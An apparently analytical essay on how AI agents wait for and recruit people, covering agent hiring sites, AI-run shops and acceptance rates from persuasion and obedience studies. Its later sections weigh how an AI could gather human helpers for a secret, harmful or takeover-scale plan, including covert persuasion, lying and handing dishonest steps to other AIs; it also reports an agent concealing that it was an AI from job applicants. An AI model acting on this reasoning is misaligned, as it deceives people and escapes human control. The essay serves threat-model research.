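Suppose a project takes 20 days of AI work and 10 days of waiting for people, one after the other. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, its 20 days shrink to about five hours. The project then takes 10.2 days instead of 30, so it is only about three times faster, and waiting grows from a third of the project's length to 98%.

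The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967 for computers that split a job among many processors. If a fraction *f* of the original time speeds up by a factor *s* and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Here *f* is two-thirds and *s* is 100, so the speedup is about 2.9. Even with an infinitely fast AI, it could not exceed 1/(1 − *f*), or 3. The speedup is smaller when the AI does less of the work. In an example about chip design, *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) supposes that generating a candidate design takes 20% of the total time. Making that stage twenty times faster speeds up the whole process by only about 24%.

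Adding more agents does not remove the limit either. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) measured how long teams of AI agents of different sizes took to finish tasks. When each part of a task depended on the part before it, extra agents made almost no difference. Even on tasks that divided neatly, the speedup was smaller than the maximum given by Amdahl's law.

The law assumes that the project stays the same, but an agent could reorganise it by sending requests early and working while it waits for replies. If all the waiting in the example could overlap with the work, the slow AI would finish in 20 days rather than 30. The fast AI would save almost no time, finishing in 10 days rather than 10.2, because it has too little work to do while it waits.

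*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies when agents should put questions to a person who is available only now and then and can answer at most one question at a time. In one example, two coding agents need the same person's attention, and adding more agents would only lengthen the queue. One of the two wants to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report. It could ask immediately, keep searching for the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds out first, which would spare the person an interruption.

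An agent might save calendar time, possibly a lot of it, by needing fewer replies. If it anticipates a supplier's questions and answers them in its first message, one round of email may replace five. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which treats human thinking as the part of a project that extra agents cannot speed up, mentions that fast AI can also be used to do more projects in the same time. An agent waiting on one supplier could be negotiating with fifty others. That raises the chance that something succeeds within ten days, but no single project that needs the ten days finishes any sooner.

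### Whether waiting uses up a run

A ten-day wait for a signature takes up ten days of a run's calendar time, but the number of working steps it uses depends almost entirely on how the agent waits.

An agent waiting for a reply can use a lot of tokens by checking too often. Suppose each inbox check uses 200 tokens. An agent that checks once a minute for ten days makes 14,400 checks and uses nearly 2.9 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window almost three times. Checking once an hour would use only 48,000. Microsoft's *Tell me when* describes this problem in agents that monitor email or prices, which either gave up after a few attempts or used up their context windows by checking constantly. Its remedy, SentinelStep, adjusts how often the agent checks and limits how much of the record stays in its context.

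An agent can stop working until something happens. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and software, says in its guide *Long-running agents* that agents spend most of their time waiting, and that human approvals alone take hours to days. On its system, a sleeping agent uses no computing power. An incoming email or a scheduled alarm wakes the agent, and the system loads its saved state before it handles the event. The agent uses tokens only to read that state and deal with the reply.

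Businesses have ordinary reasons to want agents that can wait for people. In *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (2026), Shubham Saboo and Eric Dong of Google give the examples of a new employee's first two weeks, an invoice dispute that stalls for days until a vendor replies, and a series of sales contacts spread over a month. They show developers how to build an agent that pauses during these waits. So agents in 2026 can already wait long enough for many human steps, at least when a developer has set them up for it.

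As with compaction, the agent that resumes is still in the same run only if its saved state records what it was doing and why, not just which emails are unanswered.

An agent that sleeps until it gets a reply will also miss changes that nobody tells it about. For example, the carpenter may fall ill, or the fair may move to another weekend. Many requests never get an answer, so the agent also needs an alarm set for when it should give up on one person and ask another.

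## People hired by AI agents

In 2026 AI agents began publicly hiring strangers. Some used a new website for this purpose, and two agents ran small businesses that a company had set up as experiments. A year earlier, a group of agents had tried to get a hundred people to a party. Nearly all of the work was lawful, and much of it was trivial. Willing people were usually easy to find, but the agents had trouble choosing someone, giving workable instructions and remembering what they had arranged.

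### How an agent posts a job

RentAHuman opened in early February 2026. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) compares it to a bare-bones version of freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, except that the customers are supposed to be AI agents. An agent can post a job without anyone opening a web page, using either the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving language models access to outside tools, or an ordinary programming interface (API).

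RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* describes two ways for an agent to hire someone. The agent can post a task with the place, the price and the proof it wants, such as a photograph of a shopfront, and then the agent or its owner chooses one of the applicants. It can also search the profiles by skill, location and hourly rate and book somebody directly. The site holds the payment in escrow until the worker has sent the proof and the customer has approved it.

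The agent needs proof because it cannot check the work in person. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 jobs that were open at the end of May, almost all of them on RentAHuman. Of these jobs, 37.1% required photographs and 30.9% required evidence of the worker's identity. Jobs labelled "agent" or "bot" required action in the physical world more often than jobs labelled "human" (75.0% versus 44.7%). This is consistent with agents mostly hiring people for things software cannot do, but the 72 agent jobs came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare treats the comparison as exploratory.

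### Many applicants, few hires

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February, about two weeks after the site opened. The median job paid $25 per worker and had received 29 applications, though one had received 7,815.

With that many applicants, recruitment looks quite different from the village fair, where the organiser had to ask about four people to get each steward. An advertiser doesn't ask anyone individually, so people who don't want the job can scroll past without having to refuse. Roughly one view in twenty led to an application. If 29 people apply for one place in a replaceable role, the acceptance rate hardly matters. The drawback is publicity, since the median job had 695 views.

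Few places were filled after people applied. Of the 303 jobs, 168 were still open, the posters had cancelled 50, and 37 (12.2%) were labelled "completed". The 12.2% overstates completion, because 35 of those 37 jobs showed no filled places. The jobs offered 12,049 places in total, of which 295 (about 2.4%) were filled. The paper reports 97.4% because it divides the 295 filled places by the number of jobs. This makes the market look almost fully staffed, even though one job can offer hundreds of places.

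The 2.4% figure probably understates the chance that an agent will find someone for a single errand. Some social-media campaigns had as many as 500 places each, which added many empty places to the total. The status labels suggest that about 50 of the 303 jobs, or one in six, had found at least one worker when the site was two weeks old: 39 were assigned to a worker, nine were partly filled, and two were completed jobs that showed a filled place.

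Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters were getting work done without paying for it. Someone applying for a job that involves following a social-media page may follow it immediately and attach a screenshot, and the poster can then close the job without hiring anyone. One of the two researchers applied this way, and the poster never accepted the application or paid. If this is common, people did more work than the records show. But one test cannot establish that it is common, and a new site full of curious posters who soon lose interest would produce similar figures.

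### Who posts the jobs

Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the jobs (32.7%) had arrived through programmatic channels, meaning MCP or the API. Some of these may not have come from autonomous agents, because a person can write a short script that posts jobs, or can read and approve each one before an AI assistant sends it. The count may also miss some agents, because an agent that operates a web browser looks just like a person using the site.

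The timing of the posts suggests that software sent many of them. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". This is good evidence of automation but little evidence of whose idea the jobs were.

The site's own labels are weak evidence of whether a person or an agent posted a job. In February, 300 of the 303 posters were labelled human, including every one that used MCP or the API. In YeckehZaare's data from May, 676 of 779 jobs were labelled "human", 72 "agent" or "bot", and 31 "other", and these labels can't be checked against public information. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. RentAHuman is therefore better evidence about how people respond to a site that advertises work for AI than about what agents do on their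 own.

The number of registered workers has kept rising. Two weeks after launch, the site reported 539,000. Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's July figure as more than 776,000, and the site's home page advertises over 787,000 profiles. It is hard to know how many of them would answer a message. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the site was claiming just over 70,000 workers.

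There are far fewer jobs than workers. YeckehZaare's searches at the end of May returned 980 listings on RentAHuman, more than half of which had already been cancelled. Two rival sites had one listing in total. An agent that needs cheap, simple help in late 2026 therefore has plenty of people to choose from, but nearly all of them are on one website, whose owners could close the agent's account.

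### What the workers found

The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire on RentAHuman for two days in February and earned nothing. Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers asked for $20 an hour, got no messages, cut the rate to $5 and still got none. He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, and never heard back.

Rogers then applied to deliver flowers to Anthropic's offices for $110, and this time he was accepted almost immediately. When he realised that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI startup, he stopped replying and did not deliver the flowers. The agent sent him ten messages within a day, some only half an hour apart, and then wrote to his work email address.

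The acceptance rate counts only people who agree and then do what was asked, so Rogers counts as a failure even though he said yes within moments. An agent that relied on his first answer would have been badly wrong about its progress. The agent's constant reminders also made things worse, since Rogers said they "gave me the ick".

Rogers's last job was putting up flyers for 50 cents each. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*, he took a cab to collect them, and the contact changed the meeting place while he was on his way. When he arrived, the flyers weren't ready, and he was told to come back in the afternoon. A human employer could easily have made the same mistakes. Landes describes a similar result for a $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office, which attracted 30 applicants but remained undone.

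By October people were completing some of the jobs. Pérez Colomé reports that someone was paid $70 to stand in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". A Hungarian artist named Peter Weiler, not an AI, had posted the job to try out the site. In Porto, somebody earned €9 by making a video of themselves walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes. The listing gave no reason. Some people will evidently do a short, harmless and slightly absurd task for a stranger without knowing its purpose.

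### A shop and a café with AI managers

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna the task of opening a store in San Francisco and making a profit. It provided $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and a shop on a three-year lease. Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, talks to people by phone and email, and watches the shop through security cameras.

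Luna began recruiting at once. Andon Labs says in its launch post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, that within five minutes the agent had made profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and written a job description. It had also uploaded the company's articles of incorporation to show that the business was real. It interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people full-time.

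The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that some applicants got an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes. The agent, Luna, turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had never worked in a shop. The refusals that we know of came from the agent, and we can infer little from the two hires about how many applicants would have accepted an offer.

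Hiring tradespeople went reasonably well too. Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, sent an enquiry, gave them instructions by phone, paid them when they finished and left a review. A contractor built the furniture and put up shelves. On another occasion, Luna chose a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it got stuck near the start of an alphabetical menu of locations.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that putting this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants", a guess that nobody seems to have tested by running two versions of the advertisement. The interviews took place with the camera off. Felix Johnson, one of the two people Luna hired, was wary because he knew about AI scams, according to Moneywise, but he took the job.

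The dates are clearer for Andon Labs' second business, a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona advertised for staff on Indeed and LinkedIn and interviewed people by phone. NDTV's *From Hiring Baristas To Creating Menu* describes one barista who thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April, but who had a 30-minute interview and got the job. The café went live on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026).

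The café opened 17 days after the job advertisement. Permits and suppliers probably took up some of that time, and the baristas may have been ready sooner. Still, writing the advertisement in five minutes instead of an afternoon would have barely changed the opening date.

### Managing people after hiring them

The day after the San Francisco shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if anyone could come in. The barista in Stockholm says that the pay is good but that Mona messages at all hours of the night and forgets holiday requests.

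Mona also needed its staff to correct it. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It then ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame.

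The baristas could catch these mistakes because they knew what the café was for. Someone given one unexplained errand could not have known that the order was wrong. An agent that hides its purpose from its helpers to avoid refusals therefore loses a check on its own errors, and that loss should matter more when the plan is more complicated.

Delays can also start with the AI agent, even when the people involved are ready to act. Two doctors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, visited the San Francisco shop in June and tried to buy two mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty had no authority to take payment. The sale then took about two weeks of emails, during which payment links failed and Luna left some messages unanswered, and the mugs arrived broken.

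In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The staff handbook, which Luna had written, called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, and Luna went on excusing the worker for weeks. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, adds that Luna had formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

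Someone at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning and then dismissal, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human manager would have acted much sooner.

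The lost handbook makes it doubtful that Luna sustained a single run for the roughly four months it had been in charge of the shop. If a run lasts only while the agent remembers what it was doing and why, Luna's run had at least partly broken down, and a person had to point this out. A plan with steps carried out by people would require the agent to remember dozens of things like the handbook, including what it had told each person.

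Some of these faults will not last. Andon Labs replayed the lateness case with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. But the replay tested the models' judgement after giving them the facts. Luna's main problem was that it lacked the facts, so better memory would fix more than better judgement would.

### A party for a hundred people

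AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers and a group chat that the public can join. In 2025, four of its agents set themselves the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco for the celebration, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

The agents' main difficulty was finding somewhere to hold the party. In 26 days they sent eight emails to venues: one from OpenAI's o3, which was in charge of the search, three from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and four from Claude Opus 4. They ran for only two hours a day, but eight emails is still very few for up to 52 hours of work. One venue wanted $7,500, and the agents had no money, only a budget that o3 had made up. A public library did not reply. By day 20 the project's staff had asked them to stop looking and choose a park.

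The o3 model also invented a mailing list of 93 names. All four agents spent four days trying to recover it, while several people in the chat told them that it had never existed. The false belief was hard to correct because the agents tended to accept each other's statements and save them to their memories, so each additional agent could hold another copy of the mistake.

People were much more dependable. When the agents needed someone to run the party on the day, Opus emailed two people who had signed up for it, and both said yes. Sonnet asked on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered and got the role. Visitors to the chat offered to make phone calls, pointed out that the library took bookings online, and reported that the sign-up form was broken. Other visitors wasted the agents' time by asking for emails about budgies.

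The people Opus wrote to accepted both requests, but they had already chosen to spend an evening at a party organised by AI. Most other people stayed away, even though the event was free and pleasant. On the morning of the event the agents predicted about 21 guests, so by then they had a fairly good idea of how far short they would fall.

The models in this story are well behind those of late 2026, which are far less likely to spend four days looking for a file that doesn't exist. But agents still need a budget, a phone number and somebody on the spot. AI Digest's staff and the visitors wanted the party to happen, so they supplied most of what the agents lacked.

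### The people behind the agent

Each of these agents could turn to people for help. Andon Labs signed the lease in San Francisco and approves Luna's larger purchases. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asking "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. So supervision was light from day to day, but people were available when something went seriously wrong.

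Andon Labs also gave applicants good reasons to say yes. It employs the staff itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection (Fortune, 2026). Even if Felix Johnson was suspicious of the voice on the phone, he could find a registered company behind it. An agent acting against its developers' wishes would have to recruit without that company's backing, or misuse its name and risk someone calling to check.

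Small jobs depend less on this kind of backing. The person in Porto did not need to trust whoever wanted the video, because the site was holding the €9. Escrow allows a ten-minute job between strangers with little trust on either side, but it helps much less when a job lasts months or could get the worker into trouble. A sensible person would then want to know much more than whether they will be paid.

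An agent also has to keep the marketplace's permission to use it. Mehta and Deshkumar flagged 52 of the 303 jobs using seven simple screening rules, and judged 51 of those to be genuine abuse. The site had no such screening at the time. Screening would have stopped many dubious requests without any worker having to refuse or report them.

### Why lawful work is a poor guide to harmful requests

The 29 applications for a $25 job are not a good estimate of how many people would help with something harmful, because nobody who applied to hold a sign was risking prison or hurting anyone. Many of the people involved were also there because of the AI, and a secret plan could not attract people in this way. Rogers wanted an article, Weiler was making art, and the guests in the park had come to see what the agents had written.

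We can also learn almost nothing about the reporting rate from these cases, because the workers had nothing to report. The cases do show that people like to talk about an odd employer. Rogers described his two days in a national magazine, and the baristas displayed Mona's worst purchases to every customer. This publicity did the businesses no harm and may have brought in trade, but one employee who talked this openly could end a plan that had to stay secret.

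Some evidence points the other way, because people applied for a few plainly dishonest jobs on RentAHuman. One poster wanted somebody to impersonate another person in job interviews and daily meetings, and a related job from the same poster drew 72 applications. Eight jobs asked for online accounts in bulk, and one of those drew 87 applications. So a hint of fraud does not drive everyone away when the pay is attractive. But an application takes a minute and commits nobody to anything, as the $110 flowers showed, and helping with a petty scam is far less serious than helping an AI take control of a country.

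The results apply best to a harmful plan whose human steps look exactly like ordinary errands. Someone asked to photograph a shopfront has the same reasons to agree whatever the picture is for, so the RentAHuman figures may be about right for that step. The figures no longer apply once a request begins to look strange or the worker asks what it is for.

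## People who are asked to help and refuse

A person who understands an agent's request can still refuse it. Refusal hardly matters for a ten-minute errand that many people will apply to do, but people have a reason to refuse a request that sounds odd, burdensome or wrong.

A request for help can fail in several ways, and some harm the agent's plan more than others. Suppose the organiser of the village fair asks a farmer to lend a field for parking. If the farmer says no, the organiser can ask another farmer the same afternoon. If the farmer never answers, the organiser loses as many days as it seems reasonable to wait. A farmer who keeps promising to decide next week can cause an even longer delay, because each promise gives the organiser a reason to keep waiting. The worst case is a farmer who agrees but doesn't follow through, like the reporter who agreed to deliver flowers for $110 and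 then stopped replying. The organiser stops looking for a field and may not find out that the gate is locked until the morning of the fair.

If 80% of the people asked agree to help and 90% of those follow through, 72% help. Many of the other 28% probably refuse quietly, meaning that they don't tell anyone who could intervene about the request.

### Ten particular people, or any ten

A plan that needs everyone to agree quickly becomes unlikely to succeed as the number of people grows. Suppose it needs ten particular people, and each has a 0.8 chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If broken promises lower the rate to 0.72, the chance falls below 4%. Each person would need about a 0.93 chance of agreeing for the plan to have an even chance. These figures are a little too pessimistic, because the organiser can go back to someone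 who refused and make a better offer.

If other people could fill the roles, each refusal only means asking someone else. Filling ten roles takes 12.5 requests on average if 80% of people accept, and about 33 if 30% do. If the plan needs ten particular people, the chance that all of them accept falls to about six in a million at the 30% rate.

If one person in a hundred agrees to help, an agent that needs ten helpers would have to approach about 1,000 people, and about 990 would refuse. Software can send 1,000 messages in an afternoon, so the refusals alone might not stop it. The plan is more likely to fail because there aren't 1,000 people who could do the job, or because one of the people who refused tells somebody.

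Most plans need some people who can be replaced if they refuse and some who can't. If a plan needs ten people, two of them are irreplaceable, and each of those two independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the plan can succeed at most 64% of the time, however many people the agent asks to fill the other eight roles.

### When people's answers are linked

People often give similar answers because they share a profession, read the same warning or sympathise with the same cause. This similarity can help or hurt the plan, depending on whether someone else can fill the role of a person who refuses.

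A plan that needs everyone's help is more likely to succeed when people tend to agree or refuse together, if the average acceptance rate stays the same. Suppose a plan needs ten people, who are all certain to agree half the time and each have a 0.6 chance of agreeing the rest of the time. The average acceptance rate is still 0.8, but the plan succeeds about 50% of the time, compared with 11% if each person decided independently.

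When an agent can replace people who refuse, uncertainty about the acceptance rate raises the average number of people it has to ask. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1, filling ten roles takes an average of 20 requests at the higher rate and 100 at the lower one, or 60 overall. If the rate were always 0.3, the mean of the two, it would take about 33. Asking more people helps little if they all have the same reason to refuse.

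A public warning can also lower the acceptance rate while the agent is still recruiting. Suppose the agent has filled five of ten roles when a newspaper story cuts the rate from 0.3 to 0.03. The agent will have to approach about 167 people to fill the other five roles, instead of about 17, and some of the people who had already agreed may back out.

### How much persuasion helps

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a fundraising experiment with 2,888 online participants. Some chatted by text with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, some chatted with a paid canvasser, and the rest had a chat about a neutral subject. The persuasive chats typically lasted about ten minutes. Everyone then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. On average,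 people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the neutral group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than the neutral group.

Much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything, the closest figure to an acceptance rate, was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. A six-point increase would barely affect a plan whose roles anyone can fill. Raising the acceptance rate from 0.30 to 0.36 reduces the number of people the AI must ask to fill ten roles from 33 to 28. But if a plan needs ten particular people, raising the rate from 0.80 to 0.86 doubles the chance that they all agree, from 11% to 22%.

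The same researchers also had AI systems argue about policy with people who had rated their views beforehand. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved those views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

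The AI's advantage seems to depend on people reading a lot of text, which these participants were paid to do. A stranger who gets a long email from an AI can delete it. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up a median of ten months later. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fading hardly matters if the agent needs a single quick action, but an agent that needs someone's help for months would have to keep persuading them.

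An agent might try to avoid making an awkward request by changing people's minds gradually, without telling them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

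Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If one of the survey questions had been a ballot proposal, covert persuasion would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

The main obstacle was lack of opportunity. Even after Velez and colleagues added news stories and suggested topics that steered users towards economics, basic income never came up in conversations with 40% of the covert group. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, they moved by about 0.06 standard deviations, still only about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. An agent that needs a particular person's help will therefore usually have to raise the subject itself, which gives that person a chance to refuse.

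Giving part of a £1 bonus to a respected charity is cheap, legal and something to feel good about, and changing one's mind about basic income requires no sacrifice. Someone who helps with serious harm could lose their freedom and would have to live with having done it. A technique that gets people to give 21p of a £1 bonus may therefore do little to persuade them to help with serious harm. An agent could make the request sound better by lying, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, but a person who believed the lies would no longer understand what they were agreeing to.

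### People who obey orders

The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962, most of them at Yale University, are the best-known evidence that people will knowingly hurt a stranger. An experimenter told each volunteer, the "teacher", to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake and to keep raising the voltage, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read a description of the procedure had expected only about one in a thousand to go that far, which shows that even experts can badly misjudge how many people will refuse.

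Milgram ran many versions of his obedience experiment, usually with 20 or 40 people in each. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant continuing to 450 volts. Of the 740 people in those versions, 43.6% obeyed to the end, but the rate varied widely between versions.

| Version of the experiment | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Somebody else gives the shocks while the volunteer reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
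| Two other "teachers" urge the volunteer to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Standard version | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and gives a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse | 4 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

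An AI that sends instructions by email is most like the experimenter who leaves the room in Milgram's experiment. In the two versions where the experimenter left, 24 of 80 people (30%) obeyed. The building seems to have mattered less, since 19 of 40 people still obeyed when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in another town.

The other "teachers" were actors too, and volunteers were much more likely to refuse when these actors did. When two of them refused, only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end, compared with 25 in the standard version. When two urged the volunteer to obey, 29 continued, an increase that could easily be chance. If an agent's potential helpers can talk to each other, a couple of open refusals might lead many others to refuse.

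Critics doubt that Milgram's volunteers thought they were hurting anyone. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations, the people who fully believed the shocks were painful gave weaker shocks on average than the others. PsyPost describes an earlier analysis of 91 conversations recorded just after the experiments. In them, most of the obedient volunteers justified continuing by saying they had not believed the learner was being harmed.

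Other researchers disagree. They report in Scientific American that when Milgram asked volunteers afterwards whether they had believed the shocks were real, the great majority said yes. It is hard to settle the dispute from what people said afterwards, because someone who has just given what looked like a dangerous shock has a good reason to say they never believed it was real.

Experiments with real shocks avoid most of the problem that volunteers may not believe they are hurting anyone. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers (3.3%) disobeyed in earlier studies by the same researcher, which tested how people respond to orders, including orders to give real shocks to another person. But a university would not allow shocks anywhere near as dangerous as 450 volts sounds, and these volunteers had good reason to think that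 the laboratory was keeping everyone safe.

Milgram's obedience rate of 25 out of 40 was also partly a product of his methods. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) reviews historical work suggesting that Milgram kept adjusting the procedure to get high rates of obedience, then edited his film to play down the people who resisted. The figure may therefore be closer to what a determined experimenter can get after some practice than to a natural rate at which people follow harmful orders. An agent that can learn from its failed attempts might also get more people to comply.

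Participants in Milgram's obedience experiment may also have continued giving shocks because they thought the research was worthwhile. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restaged the experiment and found that nearly everyone refused to go on once the experimenter told them they had no other choice. People who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. If this explanation is right, an agent would do better by winning people over to its aims than by giving orders. That would be difficult for a takeover-scale plan, because the plan's aim is the main reason to refuse.

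Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated Milgram's experiment with a robot in charge in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*. They assigned 20 people to the robot and 20 to a professor, and 18 people in each group pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* explains that ethical rules limited the experiment to a supposed 150 volts, a third of Milgram's maximum. The groups were too small to rule out that the robot was considerably less effective than the professor.

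SWPS University reports that in another of its experiments, 63% of people obeyed a robot supervisor and 75% obeyed a human one, and that people worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. On this evidence, people are not much less likely to obey a machine than a human. But the robots in both experiments, like the agents at Andon Labs, had a real organisation behind them that people could hold responsible.

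The volunteers also had to decide on the spot, with no chance to consult someone they trusted. Most steps that need a person's help take hours or days, which gives someone who has agreed time to change their mind.

### Advice to cheat

People sometimes already want to break a rule and need little encouragement. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. One participant in ten would be paid for the roll, at 50p a point. Nobody could check an individual answer, but honest reports should average 3.5.

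People who got no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already cheating. Those who read AI-written advice to lie reported an average of 4.59, and those who read similar advice from a person reported 4.58. Telling people that an AI had written the advice made no difference (their average was 4.61). AI-written advice to be honest had no detectable effect, and people who read it reported an average of 4.00.

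The share of people who reported a six gives a better idea of how many changed their behaviour. If everyone were honest, it would be about 17%. It was 21% without advice and 32% with the AI's dishonest advice. The advice came from GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, so a current model might write more convincing advice. But Leib and colleagues had already removed incoherent and unclear texts, and human-written advice had no greater effect, so writing quality may not have been the main limit on the advice's influence.

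The temptation was very small. The extra 0.6 points were worth about 30p to someone who was paid for the roll, or 3p on average, and only the researchers lost money. Nobody had to deceive a friend, sign a false document or risk arrest. Even so, about two-thirds of the people who read the dishonest advice did not report a six.

Participants also held themselves mostly responsible for what they reported. On a scale from 0 (entirely my responsibility) to 100 (entirely the adviser's), their average answer was about 28, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. An agent that suggests something dishonest may give people an excuse, but most will still feel that the choice is theirs.

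*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments in which machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. An agent that gives the dishonest part of a plan to another AI instead of a person may therefore avoid a likely refusal. This is a smaller version of Forethought's worry that automation will remove people's ability to refuse unethical orders.

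### People who want to help an AI

Some people don't need persuading to help an AI. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users attached to the old model protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, wrote petitions and shared stories about what it meant to them. OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found deep emotional attachment to GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, the posts came from 381 accounts over nine days, and some users described the loss as if a friend had died. The study covered only English-language posts on X, so its results can't be used to estimate what share of the model's users felt this way.

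The protest saved GPT-4o only temporarily. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying users wanted more time to adapt and preferred how it talked to them. In their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), #keep4o campaigners called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and announced organised resistance. OpenAI still removed the model. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* describes the sadness and anger that followed, and a continuing campaign to bring the model back.

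A group of users helped keep a model available for about six months longer than its developer had planned. For an agent that can replace anyone who refuses, a few thousand devoted users might be more useful than a slightly higher acceptance rate among everyone else. These users also share the same sympathy, so if one would agree to a request, many others might too.

But these users were campaigning openly to keep a product they liked, so OpenAI knew what they wanted and could still say no. Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, so it is weak evidence that someone would break the law for an AI or help it take control from people. Some might be willing to do much more than sign, while others would probably be horrified to learn that the model they missed had such a plan.

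### Pressure that backfired

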